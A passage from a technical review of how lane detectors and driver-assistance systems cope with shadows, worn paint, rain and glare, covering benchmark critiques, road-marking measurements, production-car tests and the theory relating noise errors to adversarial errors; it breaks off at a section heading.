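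The most serious gap is the missing failure rate for clean drives, which the researchers should have because the procedure uses a clean version of every case. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the failures are ordinary lane-keeping errors. In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) measured the steering of production cars in Florida and found that they were typically about 0.15 meters from the lane center in normal conditions. A deviation of 0.285 meters is about twice that, which on a straight road is a reasonable sign that something has disturbed the car. But on one sharp curve, a car in their tests drifted more than 1.2 meters from the center, and they attribute such errors to limits on steering force. LanEvil's scenes also include sharp turns. The car also starts so close to the illusion that the controller may still be settling into the lane.

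The 0.285-meter limit is also strict for a wide lane. The attack studies use 0.735 meters, enough for a car in a 3.6-meter highway lane to reach the line. The same car would reach the line after 0.285 meters only in a 2.7-meter lane. In the highway lane, a run can therefore count as a failure while the car is still 0.45 meters from the line.

The 92.31% for road damage is a share of frames, and one slow drift can produce many failed frames in a row. The number of frames may be small, since 12 out of 13 rounds to 92.31%, although larger counts can give the same percentage. Road damage lowered the lane detectors' scores the least, but without figures for the other categories, the OpenPilot test can't show whether that ranking changes in driving.

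Apollo fails in a different way, by stopping when it encounters a lane line in its path. It stopped in six of eight cases, a small sample that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%. Some of the stops may have been correct. The cases were similar to OpenPilot's, two of which included traffic obstruction, and stopping for a pedestrian or cyclist on the road is not necessarily a mistake. As with OpenPilot, the researchers do not report how often Apollo stopped on the clean versions.

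In the LMDrive test, failures rose from 11.25% in the clean baseline to 77.5% with the illusions. The clean figure does not fit the described design, since 11.25% of 40 runs is 4.5 runs. It would fit 9 failures in 80 runs, or a percentage of frames. A counting error of this size could not explain the 66-point difference, but how the cases were selected might explain some of it. Repeats of a case also share the same road and illusion, so 40 runs provide much less information than 40 different scenes would.

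LMDrive's result is also a reason for caution about the question-and-answer scores of vision-language models, because a small loss in answer quality does not guarantee safe driving. Illusions lowered the average GPT score of four such models by only about 2 points. However, LMDrive is not one of those four, and the eight driving cases may be unusually severe.

Sato and Chen propose a measure that would make these tests more informative than a single pass mark. Their end-to-end lateral deviation is the largest distance between the car and the lane center during a closed-loop drive,

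max |*L*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)|,

where *L*(*t*) is the car's sideways position at time *t* and *C*(*t*) is the position of the lane center. Publishing this distance for each clean and altered drive would show how much the illusion added, and readers could apply the limit that suits the width of the lane.

They also designed a version that needs less computation and only one camera image. It moves the simulated car one step using the detected lines, then has the car follow the true lane center, and divides the largest deviation by the number of steps. Its correlation with the closed-loop measure was at least 0.38 in every setting they tested, so it is a rough substitute, but researchers could apply it to all of LanEvil's image pairs to connect the benchmark's scores to steering without running thousands of simulated drives.

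### Tabletop vehicles

The LanEvil++ paper's section on real-world tests describes two small vehicles on a model road, although its abstract mentions failures in actual traffic scenes. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four of the simulated routes on the model road, made shadows with adjustable overhead lights and imitated road damage with textured patches.

JetBot, a two-wheeled robot with a camera, used LaneATT and completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions but only 9 of 40 with them. LIMO, a four-wheeled vehicle that steers like a car, used a system based on the vision-language model Dolphins. It completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them.

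These tests have the best clean baselines of any of the driving experiments, although LIMO's is poor, since it failed 17 of its 40 runs on the unaltered track. On all four routes, both vehicles did worse with illusions. Completion rates fell by 57.5 points for JetBot and 47.5 points for LIMO. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval around each drop is about 18 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

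The harder question is how much JetBot's failures reveal about cars. It travels at 0.2 meters per second and makes a steering decision every half second, after 10 centimeters. A car at 45 mph covers about 10 meters in that time. JetBot also has only three choices. It goes straight if the detected lane center lies in the middle fifth of the image, and otherwise turns one way or the other. (As printed, the rule turns the robot away from the lane center. This must be a misprint, or JetBot could hardly have completed 32 runs.)

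Misplacing one lane line moves the calculated center by half as much, so under this rule a centered JetBot does not turn unless the error exceeds a fifth of the image's width. An error just above that limit produces the same turn as a far larger one. A car's controller can adjust its steering by small amounts, so the point at which JetBot fails does not show how large a detection error a car can tolerate.

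Zhang and colleagues compared 50 frames from matching positions in the simulator and on the table. LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1% in simulation and 69.6% on the table, while Dolphins' GPT scores were 72.8 and 71.4. These similar averages suggest that the model road reproduced the simulated routes well, but they do not show that either resembles a full-size road with sunlight, weather and worn asphalt.

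The results also mix shadows with road damage, so it is unclear which did more harm. Zhang and colleagues attribute JetBot's failures to shadows and reflections that partly hid the lane boundaries, although they mention no reflections in describing the setup. If they are right about the shadows, the failures are mainly evidence of how partly hidden lines affect detection. They would not confirm that a detector mistakes a shadow for paint, the more distinctive danger of these illusions.

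### No independent replication

No other group appears to have replicated the photograph, cross-training or driving results, although LanEvil dates from 2024. Researchers can get part of the data from the project's website but have to request the full dataset by email. The scenes run in CARLA, a widely used simulator, so researchers with access could repeat the OpenPilot test and publish the missing clean baseline.

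The closest outside evidence concerns one type of illusion, the bright strips that sunlight casts between the bars of a railing. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes similar strips made by sunlight passing through holes in a canopy. These strips misled three lane detectors that Zhang and colleagues had not tested, and they caused OpenPilot to leave its lane both in CARLA and in a real car, where it ran on a Comma 3X device.

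This is stronger evidence than LanEvil's confidential drive that detectors can mistake light alone for lane paint on a real road. But the researchers used an automatic search to find the length, width, position and angle that best fooled the detectors. That makes the strips adversarial markings, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary railing would cause the same error. In the experiments, tracking lane lines from one image to the next prevented 58.5% to 68% of the cases in which the system would have accepted a false line. JetBot's steering rule, as described, lacks this safeguard.

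## Worn paint, rain and glare measured on roads and production cars

LanEvil's driving tests used open-source software and small robots. Road agencies and motoring organizations have tested the camera systems of production cars on real lane markings. They rarely know which lane-detection model a camera runs, but they can measure the paint and record where the car goes.

### Contrast and retroreflectivity

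CULane's No line category doesn't distinguish degrees of missing paint. Road engineers measure how visible a line is, using one quantity for day and another for night. The daytime quantity, the luminance coefficient (Qd), is a surface's brightness in daylight relative to the light falling on it. The nighttime quantity, retroreflectivity (RL), is the brightness of the light a surface returns toward the headlamps, relative to the light it receives. Both are measured in millicandelas per square meter per lux.

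Glass beads in road paint send headlamp light back the way it came, whereas bare asphalt scatters it. FDOT, Florida's transportation department, describes equipment that measures retroreflectivity at highway speed by shining a light on the markings and recording how much returns. Engineers also compare the line with its background:

contrast ratio = value for the marking ÷ value for the pavement beside it.

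Suppose a new line has a retroreflectivity of 150 on asphalt that measures 15. The contrast ratio is 10, and it falls to 3.3 once traffic has worn the line down to 50. Rain can have the same effect within minutes, because a film of water covers the line's glass beads and reflects much of the headlight beam forward, away from the car.

### Proposed thresholds

*Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024), a study for Minnesota's transportation department, reviews earlier attempts to find the level a camera needs. Lundkvist and Fors tested lane departure warning systems on public roads. EuroRAP, a European road safety program, proposed minimum values for cameras, and the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) sponsored a study of marking contrast. Kandarpa and colleagues also suggested a contrast ratio. US federal rules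 require agencies, with some exceptions, to have a method for keeping markings above the level in the last row of the table.

| | RL, dry night | RL, wet night | Daytime brightness or contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundkvist and Fors | 70 | 20 | Qd of 85, and 5 more than the pavement |
| EuroRAP | 150 | 35 | – |
| NCHRP study | – | – | Contrast ratio of 2.5 (day or night) |
| Kandarpa and colleagues | – | – | Contrast ratio of 3 |
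| US federal rule | 50 | – | – |

These proposals can give opposite verdicts on the same line. The worn line in the example, at 50 on asphalt at 15, fails the first two standards for a dry night but passes both contrast ratios. By day, a line with a Qd of 85 on pale concrete at 80 passes Lundkvist and Fors's test, although its contrast ratio is only 1.06. (The NCHRP study used a slightly different measure of daytime brightness, but that would hardly close such a gap.)

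The experiments behind such figures are also limited. Davies placed marking panels 24 to 60 feet in front of a parked car and found that its camera detected them better as retroreflectivity rose to about 400. The panels ranged from 131, more than twice the federal level, to 394, so the test could not show where detection fails or whether still brighter paint would help.

In Carlson and Poorsartep's tests of dimmer lines, cameras at night performed best on center lines with retroreflectivity between 50 and 225 and worst on lines between 50 and 75, although the second range falls within the first. They concluded that retroreflectivity alone does not always predict detection. A threshold is therefore better understood as a level below which failures become more likely than as a point at which a camera stops working.

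### Production cameras by day, at night and in low sun

Lundkvist and Fors give the clearest comparison of conditions. On primary roads, the warning systems had 99% "functionality", presumably the share of the route on which they tracked the lines, by day and at night. Functionality fell to 92% on rainy nights and to 50% when the car drove toward an extremely low sun. It was lower on secondary roads because their markings were harder to see.

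Darkness therefore did no measurable harm on the better roads in dry conditions. Detectors score much lower on CULane's night images than on its Normal ones, but the two sets may differ in more than lighting. One physical reason to expect good performance on a dry, well-painted road at night is that headlamps make retroreflective paint stand out from the asphalt, while darkness hides some of the background. A software filter that only dims a daytime photograph would not reproduce this effect.

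Pike and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. They used a Mobileye 8 EyeQ4, an aftermarket version of the camera sensor most common in new vehicles at the time. It reported its confidence in detecting each line and how far ahead it could track the line. At a test area near Moorhead, Minnesota, it tracked lines farther at night than by day. Results were slightly poorer on sections that had not been repainted than on newly painted ones.

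Pike and colleagues then tested the system at 37 sites around Minneapolis. At night, they estimated each line's brightness from its gray level in photographs, and the camera tracked brighter lines significantly farther. This is good evidence that brightness affects detection in ordinary use, but a shorter tracking distance reduces the system's margin without necessarily making it fail, and losing the last few meters of a line matters less on a straight road than on a bend.

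They also drove four 2022 vehicles through the sites: a Ford Explorer, a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota RAV4 and a Toyota 4Runner. All four driver-assistance systems could operate at every site, but they sometimes lost track of poor markings, by day and at night. Most of the undesirable behavior occurred at ramps and turn bays, where the line beside the car stops or bends away, and worn paint was not the main cause. When no dotted line continued across the opening, vehicles often drifted toward it or drove into it. Neither CULane nor LanEvil treats ramps as a separate condition, though OpenLane scores places where lanes merge or split.

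The evidence on wider paint is mixed. Davies found that 6-inch lines were easier to detect than 4-inch lines, especially at longer distances. A closed-course study for a traffic-safety trade association also found that wider lines helped somewhat in poor visibility. But in Pike and colleagues' closed-course tests in Texas, the wider lines did no better at night and worse by day, which surprised them. On Minnesota roads, the camera tracked both widths to about the same distance. Pike and colleagues still recommend 6-inch lines to keep detection reliable as the paint ages, but they base this more on the earlier studies than on their own data.

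Adding a black stripe after each white dash had a clearer effect, significantly raising the camera's confidence on Minnesota roads. On a Texas highway, this pattern outperformed both plain white dashes and white dashes with black borders, with or without glare. The black stripe leaves the white paint unchanged, so the improvement supports the idea that detection depends on the line's contrast with the road as well as its brightness.

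Low sun is the least tested of these conditions, but it produced the largest loss. Pike and colleagues found that tracking in Texas was always worse with sun glare, and the NCHRP study found that glare reduced detection confidence more than any other factor. Neither result shows the share of drives on which a car would leave its lane. The 50% figure from Lundkvist and Fors is closer to a failure rate, but it applies to systems that only warn the driver.

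### Four cars in simulated rain

Researchers at the American Automobile Association (AAA) measured the whole chain from camera to steering in four 2020 crossovers on a closed course in California. They report their tests of these advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). The lane was 12 feet wide, about 1,900 feet long and nearly straight, with a solid line on the right and a broken one on the left.

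Each car made four runs in dry conditions and four in simulated rain. Drivers accelerated to 45 mph, switched on lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, and loosened their grip so that the car steered itself. A nozzle sprayed one liter of water a minute on the windshield while the wipers ran at a middle speed. Over a windshield of about 1.2 square meters, that equals 50 millimeters of rain an hour, which is what a parked car would receive in a very heavy shower. A moving car hits more drops, so it would collect the same amount in a lighter shower.

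The researchers also pressed a stamp dipped in dirt and insect particles onto the glass in front of the cameras and made four more runs with each car. The table counts the runs that ended early because the car left its lane.

| | Dry | Simulated rain | Dirty windshield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
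| Volkswagen Tiguan | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

AAA's headline figure is higher, at 69%. Cars crossed a lane marker in 11 of the 16 rain runs, so in five runs a car must have crossed the line and still finished the course. AAA does not give the matching count for dry runs. *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*, an article on the RK Motors car website, puts the dry figure at 37% without giving a source. If that means 6 of 16 runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six, even if each car's four runs were independent.

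The Tiguan provides the strongest evidence that the spray impaired lane keeping, because it left the lane on every rain run and on none of its other runs. Among the other cars, two of 12 rain runs ended outside the lane, compared with one of 12 dry runs. The Enclave swung from side to side even in dry conditions, and the swings became wider and more frequent in the rain. The Santa Fe kept farther left in the rain during the first half of the course, then returned to roughly its usual path.

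AAA's results show that heavy spray can disable lane keeping in one popular car and disturb it in others. They are not an estimate of how often cars in general leave their lanes in rain. Each run lasted at most 29 seconds, so the 16 rain runs total less than eight minutes of driving. Lane keeping was also unreliable in good conditions. Fortune (2020) reported that most of the problems in an earlier round of AAA tests involved systems meant to keep cars in their lanes.

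The road stayed dry, so the experiment isolates the effect of water on the glass. Real rain would also dim the markings, add reflections and bring spray from other traffic. AAA measured a different part of the problem from Lundkvist and Fors, so their losses cannot simply be added. AAA also avoided sunrise and sunset, so its tests provide no evidence on low sun.

The dirty windshield had little effect in AAA's test, but AAA used a sparse pattern of spots and warns that denser dirt might have a larger effect. By contrast, mud caused the experimental steering model in the Volkswagen Passat to fail.

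None of the cars warned its driver about the rain or switched off lane keeping, according to CarPro, a car-advice website. A system that detects that its view is poor can return control to the driver. The Tiguan's failures would be less dangerous with a warning.

### Old lines, tar seams and temporary markings

Carmakers and camera suppliers have told road agencies about road features that mislead their systems. Pike and colleagues report that Mobileye asked agencies to remove old markings. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose members included Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked for fewer tar lines and concrete joints running parallel to the lane. It also warned that cameras were likely to mistake "ghost markings", the visible traces of old lines, for real ones. Carlson and Poorsartep list removal scars and crack seal among the possible causes of detection failures.

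This evidence is anecdotal, and none of the companies' statements includes a rate, such as false lines per mile of sealed cracks. Their warnings are credible because they have seen far more driving footage than any university, but they also benefit if road agencies pay to solve the problem. LanEvil has scores for simulated cracks and tire marks, but not for production cameras.

Published false-detection rates for temporary lines in work zones are equally hard to find. Work zones should be tested separately because the old line may remain visible beside the temporary one. Both may be real paint, so a score based on finding every painted line would not show whether the detector mistook the old line for the one in force.

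The nearest measured case involves real markings meant for other traffic. At large intersections, dotted lines often guide vehicles turning from the side road. Pike and colleagues observed that a car going straight could detect these dots as its own lane lines and try to follow them where they ran more along its path than across it. They don't report how often this happened.

In statistical tests, a dotted line across the opening at an exit ramp significantly improved the car's position in its lane, but one across a left-turn bay made no significant difference. Some drift remained even with the dotted lines. An agency can therefore reduce drift at exit ramps by painting these lines, without waiting for better detectors.

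The Mobileye system's two outputs, confidence and tracking distance, would not reveal most false lines. If the camera mistakes a long, straight tar seam for a lane line, both values may be high, which would normally indicate good performance. Researchers would need to compare each reported line with a map of the real ones. AAA had such a map because it surveyed its test lane before the runs. The same method could provide the missing rates on a road with sealed cracks.

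### Grading wear from dashcam video

Chowdhury, Yeruvasu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video*, assess lane quality with a smartphone on the windshield instead of the special equipment that retroreflectivity surveys need. They recorded 23 videos in South Texas and extracted 63,839 frames with their locations, about 60% from highways and the rest from rural roads. They use an existing model, YOLOP, to mark the pixels that belong to lane lines, then grade the result with two formulas.

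The Contrast Stability Index measures how sharply brightness changes between neighboring pixels. It applies a Laplacian filter, which responds strongly at edges, and takes the standard deviation of the output. Crisp paint should score high and faded paint low. The Line Continuity Ratio measures how fragmented a line is:

continuity = total length of the straight segments found ÷ number of edge pixels.

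A clean line produces long segments, while flaking paint produces many edge pixels that do not join up. (A third score compares the predicted number of lanes with OpenStreetMap and does not measure wear.)

To check the scores, Chowdhury and colleagues ranked 50 images by hand from the best markings to the worst. The continuity score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with this ranking, and the contrast score had 0.61. NIQE, a general measure of photographic quality that does not assess lane lines, had 0.57 after its sign was reversed. With 50 images, the 95% interval around the contrast score's correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.76, so the contrast score is not clearly better than NIQE, and the continuity score is more promising.

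The study also reports an R² of 0.97, which measures how closely a neural network reproduces the contrast formula's output, not how accurately it grades wear. If the formula misclassifies a shadow as faded paint, a network that reproduces its output perfectly will make the same error.

Both scores depend on YOLOP's segmentation, so there is little to score when paint is so worn that YOLOP misses it. A sealed crack that YOLOP mistakes for a lane line could get a high continuity score because its edge is long and unbroken. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation errors can affect the scores, especially for faded or hidden lines. They filmed mainly by day in clear or moderately cloudy weather.

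Dashcams could still rank thousands of miles of road for closer inspection. Repeated drives at different hours would help separate lasting wear from passing shadows. Researchers still need to drive the same roads with a retroreflectometer and a production car's camera to test whether a low score predicts dim paint and lost lane tracking. Benchmark designers could then use the scores as severity levels for real wear, which no filmed dataset offers.

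### Hidden models, driver intervention and mileage

A production car combines successive images, a steering controller and sometimes a map, and tests on single photographs include none of these. An F1 score could not show that the Santa Fe returned to its usual path in the rain. This combination also makes failures hard to explain. When the Tiguan left its lane, the detector may have lost the line, misplaced it, or found it correctly while another part of the system failed. AAA recorded the car's position but not the detector's output.

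Manufacturers do not publish these models, so outside researchers cannot run the Tiguan's detector on CULane or LanEvil and compare its scores with how the car drives. The cars also date from 2020 and 2022, and newer software may behave differently. A manufacturer can change the software without renaming the feature.

On public roads, drivers hide failures by correcting them. AAA's drivers let go of the wheel to prevent this, so its failure rates are higher than those an attentive driver would experience. Crash records understate failures because they leave out every error that a driver corrected in time.

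The current US investigation of driver assistance in poor visibility, which concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, is of little use here because its summary does not name lane lines as a cause. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the regulator moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 after identifying nine crashes. The alleged defect is that the system fails to notice when glare or airborne particles have degraded its view, or warns the driver too late. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. A separate NHTSA investigation covers responses to lane markings, but it concerns traffic violations rather than poor visibility.

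Even a complete list of lane departures would not show how much rain raises the risk without the miles driven in wet and dry weather. Suppose departures are ten times as frequent per mile in rain, and 5% of the miles driven with lane keeping on are wet. Rain would then account for only about a third of departures, and a reader of the raw counts could conclude that dry roads were more dangerous. If drivers switched the system off in heavy rain, rain's share would be even smaller.

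## Theoretical links between errors under noise and adversarial errors

Road and simulator tests measure how often a lane detector fails when nobody is trying to fool it. There is a theoretical reason to think that the results also predict how well it resists attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the adversarial errors of image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph, follow from their ordinary errors on noisy images.

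Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the most harmful change within a small size limit. Ford and colleagues relate both to the "error set", all the images a model gets wrong. Corruption robustness depends on how often adding noise to an image moves it into this set, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the original image is to the set.

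### From an error rate to a distance

An image with *n* pixel values is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Let the values run from 0 to 1, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation *s* to each. Suppose that all the model's errors lie beyond a flat boundary at distance *d* from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation *s*, whatever the value of *n*. The error rate is therefore

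*p* = Φ(−*d* ÷ *s*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

*d* = −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 1%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −2.33 and the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. The noise is much longer, typically *s* × √*n*. A common input size for ImageNet models is 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 values, which gives the noise a length of about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm, whereas an attacker can direct the whole change straight toward the boundary.

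| Error rate under noise (*s* = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error only a third farther away. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks can therefore improve together, even though a large gain in the first brings only a small gain in the second. Ford and colleagues calculate that even under very strong noise (*s* = 0.6), the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away. A change of length 5 is almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph.

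### How well the flat boundary fits

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several models. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model made errors 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. For most images, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error fell close to the line the formula predicts.

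Individual images can deviate from the formula. At *s* = 0.08, a model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would produce errors in 38% of the noisy copies, so either the model gave other wrong labels far more often than "miniature poodle", or the boundary bends sharply toward the image.

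Part of the argument doesn't require a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at rate *p*, at least half of the noisy images lie within −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this limit allows. However, the theorem limits the distance from the noisy images, not from the clean one. Since typical noise has a length close to 39, every error could in principle lie more than 30 away from the clean image. Trained models have been observed to have errors near clean images too, but there are exceptions. Adversarial training, which alters the inputs at each step to raise the model's error, protected a model that recognizes handwritten digits against small changes but lowered its accuracy under noise from 96.9% to 78.2%.

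### Gains on noise and blur, losses on fog

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that researchers disagree on whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which corruptions they average and how. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives accuracies under corruptions like those of ImageNet-C on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

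| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 91.7% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 98 |

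Adversarial training improves average accuracy but worsens mean corruption error when the ordinary model replaces AlexNet as the reference, because the error rate in fog rises from 10% to 27%. The loss of accuracy on contrast is less certain. It is five points here, compared with nine on clean images. Ford and colleagues report the same 77.0% on contrast after adversarial training, but they compare it with an ordinary model that scores 92.2%, a loss of 15 points.

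Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and contrast changes affect broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies). Training with noise or attacks makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. To test this, they filtered out fine detail before images reached a model. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 72.7% to 89.3%, but accuracy in fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9%.

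The explanation works less well in the other direction. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns because broad patterns carry more of the information in natural images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large evaluations have contradicted several explanations based on such biases in models.

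### Independence and the size of the attack

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained classifiers on five groups of animals from ImageNet and divided each model's accuracy under a disturbance by its accuracy on clean images. Over ten common disturbances, this ratio averaged 0.85 for the ordinary model and 0.84 or 0.85 for four adversarially trained ones.

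The averages are equal, but the effects on individual corruptions are large. With PGD training, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 under noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur, but it fell from 0.87 to 0.75 under reduced contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 when the image was shifted. These results agree with those of Yin and colleagues and do not show that adversarial training leaves performance under common corruptions unchanged.

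Laugros and colleagues' test in the opposite direction looks like stronger evidence of independence. Training on all ten disturbances raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97, yet the score under a one-step white-box attack stayed at 0.02. But this is also what the distance formula would lead one to expect. Their weakest attack changes each pixel value by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an image of the usual size, that adds up to a length of

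0.005 × √150,528 = 1.9,

several times the distances in the first table. If noise training had doubled the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.4, this attack would still have succeeded almost every time. A test with much weaker attacks could distinguish a small gain from none.

The strength of adversarial training also affects accuracy on corrupted images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) varied the largest change allowed to each pixel value. Average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255. Stronger training lowers accuracy on clean images, which eventually cancels the gain on corrupted ones, so the model most resistant to attack is not the best on corruptions. Studies that used only ready-made models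 trained at the usual limit could easily have missed the benefit.

On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the benefit nearly disappeared. The best adversarial training of this kind raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, while AugMix, which mixes ordinary image transformations without any attack, raised it to 52.3%. Road images are larger still, so these results are probably more relevant to lane detection than those on CIFAR-10.

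### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness. They divided both scores by clean accuracy, which reduces the effect of strong models doing well on everything. They also compared groups of models that differ mainly in how they were trained.

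| Change in training | Models compared | Adversarial score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Partly unlabelled training data | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

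The two scores change in the same direction in one row and in opposite directions in the others, although only the last row has changes significant at the 5% level in both columns. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A1 recipe moves images farther from the decision boundary but overfits the model to clean photographs. However, a score of 0.06 means about 5% accuracy on corrupted images, which is low enough that the evaluation should be checked. Even without that row, the comparison is good evidence that a classifier's corruption score cannot replace an attack test.

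Other recent results are weaker evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that narrowing an internal layer of a vision transformer lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.2% to 50.2%, while adversarial robustness was low at every width. Because adversarial robustness had little room to fall, this does not establish that it is independent of robustness to corruption. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents a frequency-based score that correlates with errors under attack and with errors under noise and blur. This does not establish a link between the two kinds of error, since two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third and none with each other.

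*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) extends testing under both corruptions and adversarial attacks to segmentation and object detection, which are closer to lane detection than classification is. Lane detectors could be tested with the same design.

### Local, structured disturbances and a curved output

Road features are much larger changes than the ones this theory explains. Suppose a shadow covers 1% of a TuSimple image and darkens it by 0.3. The shadow changes 27,648 pixel values, so the length of the change is 0.3 × √27,648, or about 50. This is more than 200 times the distance of 0.23 in the example. An optimized patch of the same size and strength would produce a change of the same length. Even if a detector's nearest error were twice as far away, the detector could still fail on both the shadow and the patch.

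The derivation and the theorem also hold for noise confined to the pixels of a patch. If 1% of random noise patches with *s* = 0.1 make a detector fail, at least half of all such patches lie within 0.23 of one that does. However, shadows and tar seams are not random noise, so neither result applies directly to them.

The structure of natural changes such as shadows removes most of the advantage that the formula gives an attacker. Suppose a shadow is described by its position, width, angle and darkness, and each of these four numbers varies normally with standard deviation *s* on a suitable scale. With a flat boundary and a 1% failure rate, the nearest failure is still 2.33*s* from the average shadow, but a typical shadow is now about 2*s* from it. The factor of 167 came from the huge number of independent pixel values, so an attacker who can only rearrange natural shadows has no equivalent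 advantage.

Such an attacker can still search for a shadow that fools the detector, and this requires no assumption about decision boundaries. If 1% of the available shadows fool a detector, 300 random tries have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 26%. An attacker can therefore exploit natural failures, provided that they can test enough shadows and reproduce the one that works. However, a detector that withstood every natural shadow could still fail on a painted pattern that no shadow resembles.

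A lane detector outputs curves, so error must first be defined. One could count an image as an error if the detector misplaces a line by more than 1.5 meters, enough to bring a car to the edge of a highway lane. The isoperimetric theorem then applies, because it holds for any error set. A flat boundary around the error set is harder to assume, because Ford and colleagues tested this only on classifiers. Many lane detectors also choose among candidate lines or cells, so a small change in the image can make the output jump.

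For changes too small to cause such jumps, measuring how far the line moves may show the link more clearly than counting failures. Suppose the line's position responds in proportion to the pixel values, and noise typically shifts it by one pixel. In a TuSimple image, with about 2.8 million values, the most harmful change of only a hundredth of the noise's length would then shift the line by

√2,764,800 ÷ 100 = 17 pixels.

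Halving the detector's sensitivity in every direction would halve both shifts. In this case, a gain under noise carries over fully to small attacks.

The results on fog and contrast are a reason to be cautious about adversarial training. Fog and worn paint both reduce the contrast between a lane line and the road, and adversarial training might teach a detector to ignore fine detail such as distant lines. No clear prediction follows from the frequency account for a fence's shadow, which has sharp edges but also darkens a broad area.

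## The same detectors under natural illusions and optimized markings

Results on classifiers do not clearly predict how lane detectors respond to shadows and patches on a road, so the detectors themselves need to be measured. LaneATT, UFLD and SCNN have published scores under both natural illusions and optimized markings, but the scores come from separate studies that trained the models on different images. Depending on how one measures the drop in score, the results suggest that the two kinds of robustness go together, that they conflict, or that the relationship is somewhere in between.

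### Four detectors and three attacks in 2021

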